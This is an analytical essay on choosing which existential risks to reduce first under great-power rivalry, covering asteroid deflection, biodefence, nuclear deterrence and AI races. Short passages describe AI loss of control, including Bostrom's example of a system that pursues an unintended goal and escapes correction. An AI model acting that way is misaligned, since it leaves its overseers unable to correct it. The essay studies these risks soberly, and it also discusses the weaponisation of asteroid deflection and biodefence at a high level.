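# Military competition, emerging technologies and the choice of which existential risks to reduce first

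## Existential risk, dual-use technology and rivalry between states

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's potential. Nuclear war, engineered pandemics, asteroid impacts and advanced artificial intelligence (AI) are the usual examples. Governments and private donors who want to reduce such risks have limited money and attention, so they must decide which to address first. Rivalry between states complicates that decision, because several of the technologies that could end civilisation, and some that could protect it, are also useful in war. A government that slows down for safety may also fall behind a less careful rival.

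### The risks

In *Existential Risks* (2002), the philosopher Nick Bostrom sorted dangers by how many people they threaten and whether the victims could recover. A fatal car crash is terminal, but only for the people in the car. The thinning of the ozone layer affects everyone, but humanity can cope with it. An existential risk is both global and terminal. One example is the impact of an asteroid 10 to 15 kilometres across, the size of the one linked to the end of the dinosaurs. "Terminal" here includes crippling disasters, which people might survive while permanently losing the chance of anything better.

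A global catastrophic risk is a risk of severe worldwide harm from which humanity might still recover, such as a repeat of the 1918 influenza. The boundary with existential risk is hard to draw in practice. Bostrom classed a nuclear exchange between India and Pakistan as recoverable, but an all-out war between the United States and Russia as existential, because nobody can be sure that civilisation would survive it. A risk factor is a condition that makes such disasters more likely or harder to handle, as a war between great powers might.

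Probabilities of existential catastrophe mostly reflect what people know at the time. Before the first atomic test, some of the bomb's builders worried that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. This was impossible, but Bostrom counts it as the first man-made existential risk, given what was known then. Asteroids are unusual because craters and telescope observations give a rough frequency of impacts. No such record exists for engineered viruses or advanced AI, so estimates of those risks are careful guesses.

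A dual-use technology can serve both peaceful or protective purposes and military or harmful ones. Bostrom gives the example of Australian researchers who were trying to develop a contraceptive for mice, for pest control, and accidentally created a mousepox virus that killed every unvaccinated animal and half of the vaccinated ones. They published the work openly. Bostrom feared that the methods used to make vaccines could also produce a deadlier smallpox.

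### Rivalry, deterrence and advanced AI

States can frighten one another without meaning to. The political scientist Robert Jervis, in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (1978), gave the standard account of the security dilemma, in which what one state does for its own safety makes another feel less safe and respond in kind. Before the First World War Britain needed a large navy to keep its shipping lanes open. That navy could also raid any coast and seize any rival's colonies and trade, so Germany had reason to fear it whatever Britain intended. When Germany built a fleet of its own, Britain saw an offensive weapon aimed at itself. (Jervis thinks the British were half right.)

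In 1958 the strategist Albert Wohlstetter argued, in RAND's *The Delicate Balance of Terror*, that counting nuclear bombs was the wrong way to judge deterrence, because a surprise attack might destroy most of them on the ground. Deterrence depends on second-strike capability, the ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons after absorbing a nuclear attack. A missile submarine hidden at sea provides this capability because it survives the destruction of its home port. Two years later, in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Another Look at the Importance of Overseas Bases*, he called securing this capability the most critical task of the 1960s, and thought it neither automatic nor easy.

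Strategic stability is the condition in which no nuclear power gains by striking first or by rushing to arm, because each has a dependable second strike. The United States and the Soviet Union wrote it into the *Soviet-United States Joint Statement on Future Negotiations on Nuclear and Space Arms* of 1990, which Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, call the only formal agreement on strategic stability to date. Both governments committed to favouring weapons that could survive an attack and to putting fewer warheads on each missile. The second measure reduces the incentive to strike first, since one hit on a missile with ten warheads destroys all ten.

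In the debate about AI, superintelligence means AI far more capable than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. A system that surpassed the best scientists, strategists and programmers would qualify, but a chess program that no human can beat does not. A decisive strategic advantage, another term from that debate, is a lead large enough for its holder to impose its will on all rivals. According to EA Forum's *Decisive strategic advantage*, a technology that could have dominated the world in the year 1000 might not be enough today. Katzke and Futerman reason that the holder would have to overcome a nuclear power's threat of retaliation, for instance by finding and destroying every submarine and mobile launcher before any could fire.

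Loss of control occurs when AI systems pursue goals their makers did not intend and people can no longer correct the systems. Bostrom imagined a machine that is given a mathematical problem and turns all the matter in the solar system into a calculator to solve it, killing the person who asked. The harm in his example comes from the wrong goal and enough power to pursue it, without any malice.

### How to choose among risks

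The usual way to choose which existential risks to reduce first is to compare how large each risk is, how few people are already working on it, and how far extra effort would reduce it. Philanthropists call these criteria importance, neglectedness and tractability.

The astronomers Carl Sagan and Steven Ostro gave an early worked example in *Long-Range Consequences of Interplanetary Collisions* (1994). They took an impact large enough to wreck civilisation to occur about once in 500,000 years and to kill perhaps 1.5 billion people, an average of 3,000 deaths a year. Tobacco was then killing about 3 million people a year, a thousand times as many, so by this measure preventing asteroid impacts was less urgent.

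Sagan and Ostro took seriously the objection that the end of civilisation is a different kind of loss from any number of separate deaths. But they saw that this only groups asteroids with other threats to civilisation, such as new pandemics, biological weapons and runaway warming. Someone would still have to show that asteroids are the worst of these. There was still a case for some work on asteroids, because a small risk can deserve early attention if it is cheap to reduce. A proposed telescope survey would have found more than 95 per cent of the threatening objects within 30 years for $300 million.

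Military use undermines this method because the method assesses each risk separately. A remedy for one risk may increase another, and that harm then has to be subtracted from the benefit. Skeptic recounts an ancient story that Sagan told to make this point. The people of Camarina, in Sicily, drained a marsh to improve public health, and enemies whom the marsh had kept out came in and destroyed them. The risk that a new technology removes is often better known than the risk it creates. Sagan and Ostro could put the chance of a civilisation-disrupting impact at one in a few thousand per century, but they could say only that the probability of someone misusing a defence against it was unknown and, they thought, probably much higher.

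A rival may also exploit a state's caution, so how far a government can reduce a risk by holding back depends on what other governments do, which it has to guess. Jervis held that the fear of being exploited drives the security dilemma more strongly than anything else. His example is the American debate over whether to rush to build the hydrogen bomb, then known as "the super". Opponents of a crash programme believed that the United States was far enough ahead to be safe even if the Soviet Union temporarily took the lead. Advocates replied, "If we let the Russians get the super first, catastrophe becomes all but certain."

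Both sides could agree on the dangers of the weapon itself, but they disagreed about how bad it would be to come second. A state's view on that question determines how cautious it thinks it can be. It can wait and see if it could survive a rival's cheating, but not if it expects a rival's success to be fatal. This is why arguments about AI depend so heavily on belief in a decisive strategic advantage.

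Fear can also narrow the options that officials consider. Jervis quotes a 1903 British army memorandum on building a railway towards the border between Persia and Afghanistan. Its writer considered what would happen if only Britain built, if only Russia built, and if both built, but left out the case in which neither did.

### Who decides

Only governments can make agreements with one another, and they set the laws and budgets within which everyone else works. Armed forces decide how quickly a new technology enters their weapons and how much of a decision to fire stays in human hands. They have incentives to move quickly, but they also have misgivings. In *Assessing the Dangers* (2023), the arms-control analyst Michael Klare describes asking Lieutenant General Jack Shanahan, then head of the Pentagon's AI centre, about nuclear command. Shanahan said that nobody was keener than he was to bring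 AI into the Department of Defense, but that nuclear command and control was the one area where he would pause. The 2021 report of a national commission on AI also combined urgency with some caution. It warned that American forces could lose their technical edge within a decade unless they adopted AI faster, and it gave four of its 756 pages to steps against unintended escalation.

AI developers choose which systems to train, when to release them and with what safeguards, and they have knowledge that governments need. In the OpenAI paper *AI and International Security*, Pruet, Makanju and colleagues (2026) compare the laboratories' position to that of the nuclear scientists whose technical advice made theories of deterrence possible. The national security leaders they interviewed were deeply unsure what to prepare for. Shanahan, by then retired, described decision-makers who hear from one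 side that AI will end the human race and from the other that it cannot add four-digit numbers. A laboratory that supplies the missing facts has a commercial stake in how governments interpret them, so people without that stake need to check its advice.

Philanthropic funders have the least power of the four but the most freedom to choose. They cannot change a great power's incentives, but they can pay for work that no ministry or company has reason to support. Founders Pledge, which advises donors, applied the usual criteria of importance, neglectedness and tractability to rivalry itself in its *Great power competition and transformative technologies report*. Its analysts judged the problem important, but were unsure how large the effects are and, in some cases, whether competition raises or lowers the risk. They found little charitable money aimed at the problem. They were most worried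 about tractability, because states have strong reasons to compete and people inside those states have reasons to encourage it. They identified modest opportunities, such as research on safety culture in government bureaucracies, better threat assessment, and measures against proliferation.

The same ranking of existential risks does not suit everyone. A foundation looks for neglected work because its money goes further there, but a defence ministry cannot drop nuclear deterrence just because many others are already thinking about it.

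### From asteroids to AI

In the summer of 1994, a comet was about to strike Jupiter and some weapons scientists were proposing to deflect asteroids with nuclear explosives. Sagan and Ostro advised mapping the asteroids and putting off building the means to deflect them. Waiting was reasonable because a survey would probably give decades of warning, and no country stood to make money by acting first.

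Bostrom's 2002 paper argued that the greatest existential risks of the next century or two come from human activity. He gave his subjective opinion that it would be misguided to put the chance of an existential disaster below 25 per cent. He doubted that anyone could ban a feasible technology with large commercial potential, and asked what safety a national ban would bring if less scrupulous countries carried on. His main proposal, now usually called differential technology development, was to influence the order in which technologies arrive by speeding up those that reduce risk and slowing those that increase it. The paper also contains several ideas that have since come to compete with one another. Bostrom thought that advances favouring offence and defence equally were welcome if responsible countries made them, because they widened those countries' lead over potential enemies. He defended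 pre-emptive force as a last resort against a state that insisted on building something lethal to everyone. He also hoped for an international security system that could prevent arms races altogether.

Toby Ord returned to the asteroid problem in *The Precipice* (2020). He considered an impact caused by humans extremely unlikely, but thought it might still be a bigger risk than a natural one.

By then attention was moving to AI. In 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to reach artificial general intelligence, meaning AI roughly on a par with capable humans at most cognitive work. Katzke and Futerman argued the same year that the premises of the case for racing themselves imply that a race would be extremely dangerous. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall,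 Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) quote President Donald Trump's "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" and describe three ways a race could go wrong: the rival could reach superintelligence first, the race could cause a war, or humans could lose control of what they have built. They also judge that China does not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence. Much of the American case for haste depends on whether that is true and would remain true if the United States sped up.

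There are six competing views about what to do first. One is that protective technology should have priority, as long as it is not also a weapon. Another is that preventing war between great powers should come first, because war makes so many other dangers worse. Some strategists want the more careful side to keep a lead in AI and use it to work on safety. Others would deter any bid for dominance by threatening to sabotage the projects behind it, and a fifth group wants the leading states to slow down or stop together. A sixth group doubts that there is a real race to superintelligence and gives priority to the military uses of AI that already exist. These groups disagree about how large the risks are relative to one another, whether competition really lowers safety, how advanced AI would affect nuclear deterrence, and whether rivals can verify each other's restraint.

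## Protective technology first, if it is not also a weapon

People who would put protective technology first usually start from doubts about bans. Bostrom thought an imperfect ban was good enough for chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, because a little cheating does only a little harm. He thought it was not good enough for a machine that could copy itself in the wild and destroy the biosphere, because a single violation might kill everyone. His alternative, differential technology development, is to develop protection before the danger arrives.

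### The case for changing the order

In biology, Bostrom wanted faster work on vaccines, antiviral drugs, protective gear and diagnostics, and slower work on biological weapons and the means of spreading them. Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues (2022), in *Differential technology development*, turned the idea into advice for research funders and regulators, citing clean energy as a precedent. Anders Sandberg, in *Differential Technology Development*, explains that the price of solar modules fell by about 20 per cent each time cumulative shipments doubled, so early spending made panels cheaper for later buyers.

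Some protective technologies alter the dangerous technology, like the code locks that the United States began putting on its nuclear weapons in the 1960s. Others limit the damage, as vaccines do, or do the same job with less danger, as solar power does. Sandberg sees no strong reason why vaccines had to come after long sea voyages, and thinks that developing vaccines first would have prevented the great epidemics in the Americas.

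Acceleration has a practical advantage over prohibition, because a single funder who sees the value of a protective technology can get it started, while a voluntary ban fails if any one laboratory misjudges the danger. If ten laboratories each have a 10 per cent chance of wrongly going ahead, the chance that at least one does so is 65 per cent. Sandberg counts this in favour of acceleration, but the advantage holds only while funders are right about what protects people. If the technology they favour is also a weapon, ten independent funders pose the same problem as the ten laboratories, because only one has to misjudge the danger for work to begin.

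Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, reached a similar position in *My Techno-Optimism* (2023). He wanted to accelerate technologies that make it easier to defend than to attack, including cleaner indoor air, early detection of epidemics and more secure software. His reasons were partly political. He argued that where defence is easy, people can protect themselves without handing power to a central authority.

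All this requires predicting what a technology will do and then changing its timing. Sandbrink and colleagues conclude only that both are sometimes possible. Sandberg recalls that Hiram Maxim wrongly expected his machine gun to make war impossible. Soviet censors let Pyotr Ufimtsev publish his work on surfaces that do not reflect radar because they saw no military value in it, and American engineers then used a translation in their stealth bomber project. Sandberg thinks prediction is easier when the danger follows from a defining feature of the technology. For example, physicists could foresee that nuclear weapons would be far more destructive than conventional ones because nuclear reactions release so much more energy than chemical ones.

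### When protection and attack share a technology

Sandberg concedes that the approach will fail where the parties believe that one side's gain is the other's loss. Military rivals often believe exactly that. Jervis thought that the security dilemma was mildest where defence has the advantage and where each side can tell the other's defensive preparations from offensive ones. (Missile defence is the usual example of a shield that frightens, because its owner might feel freer to strike first.)

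Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe argue in *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?* (2019) that whether defence has the advantage can depend on how much both sides invest. For example, when neither side searches very hard for flaws in software, an attacker has a good chance of finding one that the defender missed. When both search almost exhaustively, the defender has already found and repaired nearly everything the attacker could use. Greater investment by both sides then helps attackers at first and defenders later. This makes funding decisions harder, because a protective technology may help attackers before it protects anyone.

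It also matters who else can build the technology. Sandberg's survey of past bans found that they are more likely to work when the equipment is large, expensive and visible, when few people want the technology, and when one authority decides. A state can safely postpone a dangerous technology only if others will postpone it too, or if it would notice in time that they had not.

*Beyond Defensive Technology*, an essay that builds on this work, raises the possibility of technologies that work only when used for defence. These would remove the problem, but the standard is hard to meet, as asteroid deflection shows.

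### Asteroid deflection

Sagan and Ostro objected that any method able to push an asteroid off a collision course could also push a harmless one onto it. They thought the second task harder, but not by orders of magnitude. In 1994 astronomers knew of about 100 near-Earth asteroids a kilometre across, and only about one a century would pass close enough for an attacker to divert. Nuclear explosions totalling about 60 megatons could make the best candidate, 1991 OA, hit the Earth in 2070. A full survey would list some 2,000 such asteroids, and one suitable for an attack might then turn up within a few years. The survey that they supported would therefore also make an attack easier to plan.

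They thought the restraints on an attacker were weak. Many countries would be watching 1991 OA, but a government might keep orbital data to itself, and it could set off its bombs behind the asteroid, out of sight of the Earth. They also feared public alarm. Astronomers cataloguing 30,000 smaller objects would find thousands of passes closer than the Moon before they found a real collision course, and frightened voters might demand an unnecessary defence.

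The dilemma can be put as a condition. Let N be the natural chance of a catastrophic impact this century and e the share of it that deflection would prevent. Let A be the chance that someone attempts an attack because the technology exists, and s the chance that the attempt succeeds. If natural and deliberate impacts do equal harm, developing the technology lowers the total risk only when

eN > As.

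In *The Precipice*, Toby Ord estimated a 1 in 6,000 chance that an asteroid between 1 and 10 kilometres across would hit Earth in an average century. For the next century his estimate was 1 in 120,000, because astronomers have found about 95 per cent of these asteroids and can check their paths. For asteroids wider than 10 kilometres, he estimated 1 in 1.5 million for an average century and less than 1 in 150 million for the next.

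Nobody has a comparable figure for misuse, so the table below uses an assumed range. It also assumes that the deflection system never fails and that one attack in ten succeeds. The figures for asteroids of 1 to 10 kilometres are Ord's.

| Chance that someone attempts an attack this century | Impact risk added | Added risk as a multiple of 1 in 6,000 (average century) | Added risk as a multiple of 1 in 120,000 (next century) |
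|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 1 in 1,000 | 6 | 120 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 0.6 | 12 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 0.06 | 1.2 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 1 million | 0.006 | 0.12 |

On these assumptions, the two risks are equal when the chance of an attempt is 1 in 600 for an average century, but 1 in 12,000 for the next one. Telescopes have cut the known natural risk twentyfold, so a deflection system built now could prevent only a twentieth as much of it, while the risk of misuse is the same. Cost estimates that leave out misuse can therefore overstate the benefit. In 2007 Jason Matheny estimated that detecting and deflecting asteroids could save a year of human life for $2.50, assuming a $20 billion programme that halves a one-in-a-million risk of extinction. His arithmetic is correct, but if the programme itself added a one-in-two-million risk of extinction, it would cancel that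 reduction and save no lives on average.

The condition changes completely once astronomers find an asteroid that is going to hit. N is then close to 1, and almost any plausible risk of misuse is worth accepting. This is the best argument for waiting, provided that the warning is long enough. Byers and Boley (2023), in *Planetary Defence*, give a useful rule for how hard one has to push. To move an asteroid's closest approach by one Earth radius, its speed along its orbit must change by roughly

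Δv = 3.5 cm/s ÷ T,

where T is the number of years before the encounter. With ten years to spare, 3.5 millimetres per second is enough, for an object travelling at something like 30 kilometres per second. Comets from the outer solar system are the exception. They may make up a quarter of the serious impact hazard, according to Sagan and Ostro, and might give only a few months' warning. Waiting offers no protection against them, though in 1994 a system that could stop one was probably beyond anyone's means.

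Christian Ruhl argues in Founders Pledge's *Why we don't worry about asteroid weapons* that hardly anyone would want an asteroid weapon. It would be indiscriminate, usable only once, hard to conceal and so slow that the political situation might have changed by the time it arrived. A state with nuclear missiles would gain little from it, and a cult that wanted to kill everyone would find biological weapons far cheaper. Ruhl is unconvinced by the common argument that armed forces only want weapons with a clear military purpose, because the Soviet biological weapons programme is a counterexample.

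He also argues that defence has a natural advantage, because a defender can push the asteroid anywhere except at the Earth. Under Byers and Boley's rule, if an asteroid is due to miss by the distance of the Moon, about 60 Earth radii, turning it into a hit takes about 60 times the push needed to move it by one radius, and the push must be in the right direction. The attacker must also control the asteroid's speed to within a few millimetres per second, while a defender can overshoot. Sagan and Ostro's claim that the two tasks are comparable therefore holds only for an attacker who waits for an unusually close pass.

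But the defender's advantage shrinks as the asteroid approaches. A country that notices the attack with one year left needs ten times the push it would have needed with ten years left, and a spacecraft ready to deliver it. Ruhl's reply works best if several countries already have deflection technology, but Sagan and Ostro called it wildly unrealistic to distribute the technology so that countries could check one another.

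The means of deflection matters too. In 2022 NASA deliberately crashed its DART spacecraft into Dimorphos, an asteroid about 170 metres across. Byers and Boley calculated that the collision would change the asteroid's speed by about one millimetre per second. A kilometre-wide asteroid of the same density has about 200 times the mass, so moving it by one Earth radius with ten years' warning would take hundreds of such collisions. A spacecraft like DART could therefore help to save a region from a smaller asteroid without giving its owner a weapon that could end civilisation. Nuclear explosives have properties that an attacker would also want. NASA reported in 2007 that explosions near the surface were 10 to 100 times more effective than the alternatives it had studied, and they can push an asteroid in whichever direction the operator chooses.

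This suggests developing spacecraft that deflect asteroids by colliding with them, and holding off on a ready-made nuclear system until one is needed. Holding off would not remove the danger altogether, because some states already have nuclear warheads and large rockets. The test of whether a protective technology is also a weapon should therefore include only the misuse risk that a deflection programme adds to what those states could already attempt.

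Ruhl concludes that donors should favour general arms-control expertise, technology forecasting and the security of dangerous information, because asteroid attack is one highly specific possibility among many and nobody is good at predicting future weapons. He is persuasive about where a donor's next dollar should go, but whether to build a nuclear deflection system is a separate decision, for which a "low likelihood" of asteroid weapons may still be too high. The table's break-even point for the next century is 1 in 12,000, and he gives no number to compare with it. His scepticism about prediction is also a problem for differential technology development, which works only if someone can tell which future technologies to hold back.

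### Biological defence

Biological research is cheap, easy to hide and possible in thousands of laboratories, whereas a nuclear deflection system would be large and visible, and few countries could build one. Delay is therefore a weaker option against biological risks, and reducing them depends mostly on developing protection faster. But a laboratory testing a vaccine may need the pathogen that the vaccine is meant to stop. In September 2001 the New York Times reported that American agencies had built a copy of a Soviet germ bomblet and planned to reproduce a strain of anthrax thought to resist vaccines. Officials described the work as defensive, but a foreign intelligence service that discovered it could hardly have known whether that was true.

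The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 allows states to keep dangerous agents for protective purposes, so the legality of a stockpile depends partly on why a state keeps it, but the treaty has no inspectorate to verify the reason. A rival may also see a campaign to immunise soldiers against a rare disease as preparation for an attack, because immunisation removes one of the government's main reasons not to spread the disease.

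Some protective technologies are closer to weapons than others. Air filters, masks and sensors for unfamiliar pathogens can be developed without making a dangerous germ, are easy for outsiders to recognise, and offer an attacker comparatively little help. Sandberg recommends better screening of DNA orders, so that suppliers catch dangerous sequences that are not on existing lists. Research that makes a pathogen more transmissible in order to prepare for it is at the other extreme, because it deliberately creates the danger. Sandberg would pair such research with faster work on vaccines against the whole class of pathogens, and with weak points deliberately built into the organisms. These measures help with accidents more than with rivals. A government worried about a rival's suspicions could share the vaccine, giving up the one-sided protection that made the vaccine look like part of an attack.

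### Winter-safe deterrence

In *Winter-Safe Deterrence* (2015), Seth Baum looked for ways to deter attack without risking nuclear winter, in which soot from burning cities could block sunlight and ruin harvests across the world. People in countries far from the fighting could starve. Baum suggested limiting the whole world to about 50 nuclear weapons and relying on other weapons for much of the deterrence. The candidates included neutron bombs exploded too high to start fires and biological agents that do not spread from person to person.

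The strongest argument for this change is that governments would not have to give up deterrence. If war broke out, many more people would survive. If, for illustration, the change cut the chance of a war causing nuclear winter from 50 per cent to 5 per cent, war could become almost ten times as likely and the total risk of nuclear winter would still be below its original level.

Critics focused on the biological option, which would violate the Biological Weapons Convention and weaken the taboo that supports it. Their objection is hard to answer because a factory for a non-contagious agent could conceal work on a contagious one, and many more countries can build such a factory than a nuclear arsenal. The proposal would then reduce one existential risk while making another easier to create.

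The nuclear limit of fifty weapons, shared among nine nuclear-armed states, would leave each with five or six, and a surprise attack might destroy a force that small unless most of it were hidden at sea. Some non-nuclear substitutes would make this worse. An accurate conventional missile causes no nuclear winter, but it might destroy a rival's few remaining nuclear weapons, and the rival could respond by building more. Winter-safe deterrence requires substitutes that can punish an attacker but not disarm it, and every nuclear state would have to accept them at about the same time.

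### Superintelligence before nanotechnology

Some of the most dangerous technologies might also protect against others, and in that case the order in which they arrive could matter a great deal. Bostrom argued in 2002 that superintelligence should come before advanced nanotechnology, by which he meant machines able to build a wide range of objects with atomic precision. A superintelligence could help design defences against destructive nanomachines and shorten the period in which the world had the weapon but no protection. Nanotechnology would do little to make superintelligence safer. Since humanity would have to face the dangers of superintelligence at some point anyway, he thought it better to face them first and have the help. (He allowed an exception if the safest route to superintelligence ran through copying human minds into computers, which nanotechnology would make much easier.)

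To illustrate the argument with invented numbers, suppose that superintelligence carries a 20 per cent risk of catastrophe whenever it arrives, and that nanotechnology carries a 10 per cent risk without a superintelligence's help but 2 per cent with it. If nanotechnology comes first, the chance of surviving both is 0.9 × 0.8, or 72 per cent. If superintelligence comes first, it is 0.8 × 0.98, or about 78 per cent.

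Bostrom's argument depends on its first assumption, that the risk from superintelligence is the same whenever it arrives. If hurrying to get there first raised that risk from 20 to 27 per cent, the advantage would disappear. Rivalry makes such an increase more likely. A system able to design defences against nanoweapons could presumably design the weapons too, and a foreign government could not easily tell which its owner had asked for. That government would then have a reason to hurry as well, and less time for safety work. The argument therefore supports developing superintelligence before nanotechnology, but not necessarily as soon as possible.

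Sandberg reports a version of the argument that calls for a cautious but speedy approach, because delay leaves the world exposed to other dangers. He leaves open whether this argument is correct, and notes that even a superintelligence might not be able to handle some risks. He is more definite that, within AI, methods for making powerful systems safe should come before the systems themselves. Even these methods may have a military use, since an army would also want a powerful system that reliably did what it was told.

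## Preventing great-power war first

Much of the trouble with protective technology comes from rivals' fear of it. A government that trusts its neighbour has little reason to fear the neighbour's vaccine stockpile. Some researchers would therefore work on reducing rivalry first, because they think it raises several risks and that easing it would lower them all.

### War as a risk factor

In *The Precipice*, Ord suggested measuring a risk factor by how much total existential risk would fall without it. He put the total risk over the next hundred years at one in six, and guessed that about a tenth of it would disappear if we knew the great powers would not go to war in that time. By that estimate, great-power war contributes between one and two percentage points. He put the risk from nuclear war alone at one in a thousand.

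William MacAskill made a stronger-sounding claim in *What We Owe the Future* (2022), that most of the risk lies in futures with "a hot or cold war between great powers". Founders Pledge investigated this claim in a report on great-power competition, published jointly with the Centre for International Governance Innovation, a Canadian think tank. The report cautiously supports his view, concluding that competition between the richest and strongest states is probably one of the biggest drivers of existential risk.

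A list of risks arranged by hazard leaves out drivers such as great-power rivalry. In 2022 Congress required an official assessment of global catastrophic and existential risks, and RAND (2024) covered six: AI, asteroid and comet impacts, nuclear war, severe climate change, severe pandemics and supervolcanoes. Great-power rivalry affects at least four of these but is not on the list.

War could also end civilisation directly. In 80,000 Hours' *Great power conflict*, written for people choosing a career, the researcher Stephen Clare estimates that the chance of a great-power war by 2050 is about one in three. Great powers have fought about two wars a century over the past 500 years. At a constant 2 per cent a year, the chance of at least one more in the next 80 years would be about 80 per cent. Nuclear weapons, trade and democracy may have lowered the rate since 1945. But even at the old rate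 there was a 20 per cent chance of 80 years without a great-power war, so the peace since 1945 is only weak evidence that the rate has fallen.

Most wars are small, but a few are enormous. In the dataset Clare uses, which covers 95 wars since 1816, the median war killed 8,000 people in battle and the average was 334,000. The political scientist Bear Braumoeller fitted a statistical model to this pattern, and it gives any one war at least a 1 in 3,300 chance of killing everybody. At that rate, fifty wars in the next century would carry a 1.5 per cent risk of extinction. Clare thinks this is too high, since such a war would have to be more than 100 times larger than the Second World War and there is no data on wars near that size. When he instead adds up the risks from nuclear, biological, AI, conventional and unknown future weapons, at about 0.005 per cent each, he gets 1 in 4,000. His final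 estimate of the chance that war directly causes lasting damage this century is 0.05 to 2 per cent, which excludes any increase in other risks caused by war and tension.

### War, accidents and the spread of weapons

Founders Pledge examined seven effects of technological competition, in three groups: a higher risk of war, a higher risk of accidents, and the spread of dangerous technology.

War becomes more likely when a state fears how powerful its rival will become. China's economy has been growing faster than America's, which Clare sees as a commitment problem. A settlement that both governments consider fair today may seem unfair to one of them in ten years, and neither can commit to not reopening it. AI could cause a similar shift in power much faster. If a government expected a rival's AI to be able to find its missile submarines within two years, it might prefer to fight now.

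Military superiority may deter attacks, but Richard Danzig, a former US Navy secretary, argued in *Technology Roulette* (2018), written for the Center for a New American Security, that it does not prevent accidents, which need no hostile intent. Danzig expected the pursuit of superiority to make armed forces more likely to lose control of their own technology, and he thought that nobody could reliably estimate how much more likely. Faster decisions also make errors harder to catch. According to the Global Challenges Foundation's *Global Catastrophic Risks 2026* (2025), AI-assisted decisions put pressure on each side to match the other's speed, and commanders may act on a machine's recommendation because they have no time for a detailed analysis. An error of that kind in a crisis could start the war that both sides were trying to deter.

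Danzig observed that other countries almost always copy a military innovation soon after it appears, and are likely to spend less on safety. Biological weapons are a particular worry because they may come to offer poorer states some of the deterrent value of nuclear weapons at a much lower price. Wan (2025), in *Weapons of Mass Destruction*, thinks geopolitical tension and new technology are already eroding the old safeguards against such weapons.

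Clare adds that tension between great powers can disrupt cooperation on other risks, even without new weapons. In 2022 China broke off climate talks with the United States over a dispute about Taiwan. That same year, with relations at a low point after the invasion of Ukraine, Russia's delegation reportedly held up efforts to strengthen the Biological Weapons Convention.

Competition has sped up the development of powerful technologies in the past, as Founders Pledge argues, but the size of each of these effects is still mostly guesswork.

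### What preventing a war would be worth

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose that the chance of an AI catastrophe this century is 10 per cent if there is a hot or cold war between great powers and 4 per cent if there is not, and that the chance of such a war is 30 per cent. The total risk is then

0.3 × 10% + 0.7 × 4% = 5.8%.

A diplomatic effort that cuts the chance of war from 30 to 20 per cent lowers the total AI risk by 0.6 percentage points, to 5.2 per cent. A direct safety measure, such as better testing of AI systems before release, might instead remove a twentieth of the AI risk whether or not there is a war. That would lower the total by 0.29 points, about half as much as the diplomatic effort.

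The example also helps to reconcile MacAskill's "most" with Ord's "a tenth", because a large share of the risk can occur in futures with a war without the war causing all of it. Just over half of the total risk, 3 points out of 5.8, is in futures with a war, but ruling out war would remove only 1.8 points, because the peacetime risk of 4 per cent would remain.

The ranking is easy to reverse, as the table shows by changing one assumption at a time.

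| Assumption changed (all numbers invented) | Gain from diplomacy, in percentage points | Gain from the AI safety measure, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.60 | 0.29 |
| War also raises the risk of a catastrophic pandemic, from 1% to 3% | 0.80 | 0.29 |
| AI risk without a war is 8%, instead of 4% | 0.20 | 0.43 |
| Diplomacy cuts the chance of war only to 29% | 0.06 | 0.29 |

The assumption in the last row is the most doubtful. Diplomacy would have to cut the chance of war by nearly five percentage points to match the safety measure, and nobody knows how much that would cost or whether any outsider could achieve it.

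Clare guesses that reducing the chance of conflict by a given amount is at least ten times harder than reducing a specific risk, such as a biological catastrophe, by the same amount. But he counts five routes from great-power conflict to existential catastrophe, so reducing the chance of conflict lowers five risks at once. With five times the benefit and ten times the difficulty, working to prevent conflict would be about half as good as working on a specific risk. He advises people to work on a specific risk unless they would be at least two or three times as effective at preventing war, but says this calculation is very rough and could easily be wrong.

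The example may still overstate what diplomacy can achieve. If the money that removes 5 per cent of AI risk could remove only 0.5 per cent of the chance of war, that chance would fall from 30 to 29.85 per cent, and the gain would be 0.009 percentage points. This is about a thirtieth of the gain from the safety measure, and it would rise to only about a sixth if war added to five risks of the same size. Preventing war removes only the part of each risk that war adds, while a direct measure can also reduce the rest.

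Another problem with the 30 per cent is that "cold war" has no agreed threshold. If relations between the United States and China already qualify, the chance is close to 100 per cent and it is too late to prevent one. Diplomats would then try to make the cold war less dangerous, which in the example means lowering the 10 per cent and may be easier than preventing a war.

### How experts size the risks

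The Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament in 2022 with 169 participants, some of them specialists in the risks and others superforecasters, people with a record of accurate short-range predictions. They forecast in several stages, read one another's reasons and had incentives to persuade one another. The specialists' median estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 was about 3 per cent, and the superforecasters' was 0.38 per cent. For extinction by nuclear war, the figures were 0.55 and 0.07 per cent. Both groups thought AI much more likely than nuclear war to cause extinction, but the specialists' estimates for each were seven or eight times as high, and months of argument hardly narrowed the gap. The tournament closed just before the release of ChatGPT, so its AI estimates are now mainly of historical interest.

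The institute's later work found similar gaps. In its 2024 study of nuclear risk, the median specialist gave a 5 per cent chance that nuclear weapons would kill at least 10 million people by 2045, and the median superforecaster gave 1 per cent. The institute also had people worried about AI spend several weeks debating sceptics. At the end, the worried group's median estimate of the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 was about 20 per cent, and the sceptics' was about 0.1 per cent.

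Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) compared 24 AI risks in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*. They used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, see the panel's answers and reasons, and may then revise their own. The 272 experts, from 37 countries, went through three rounds between September and November 2025. For each risk on which they had relevant knowledge, they spread 100 percentage points over five levels of harm. The highest level, "catastrophic", meant, for example, more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses.

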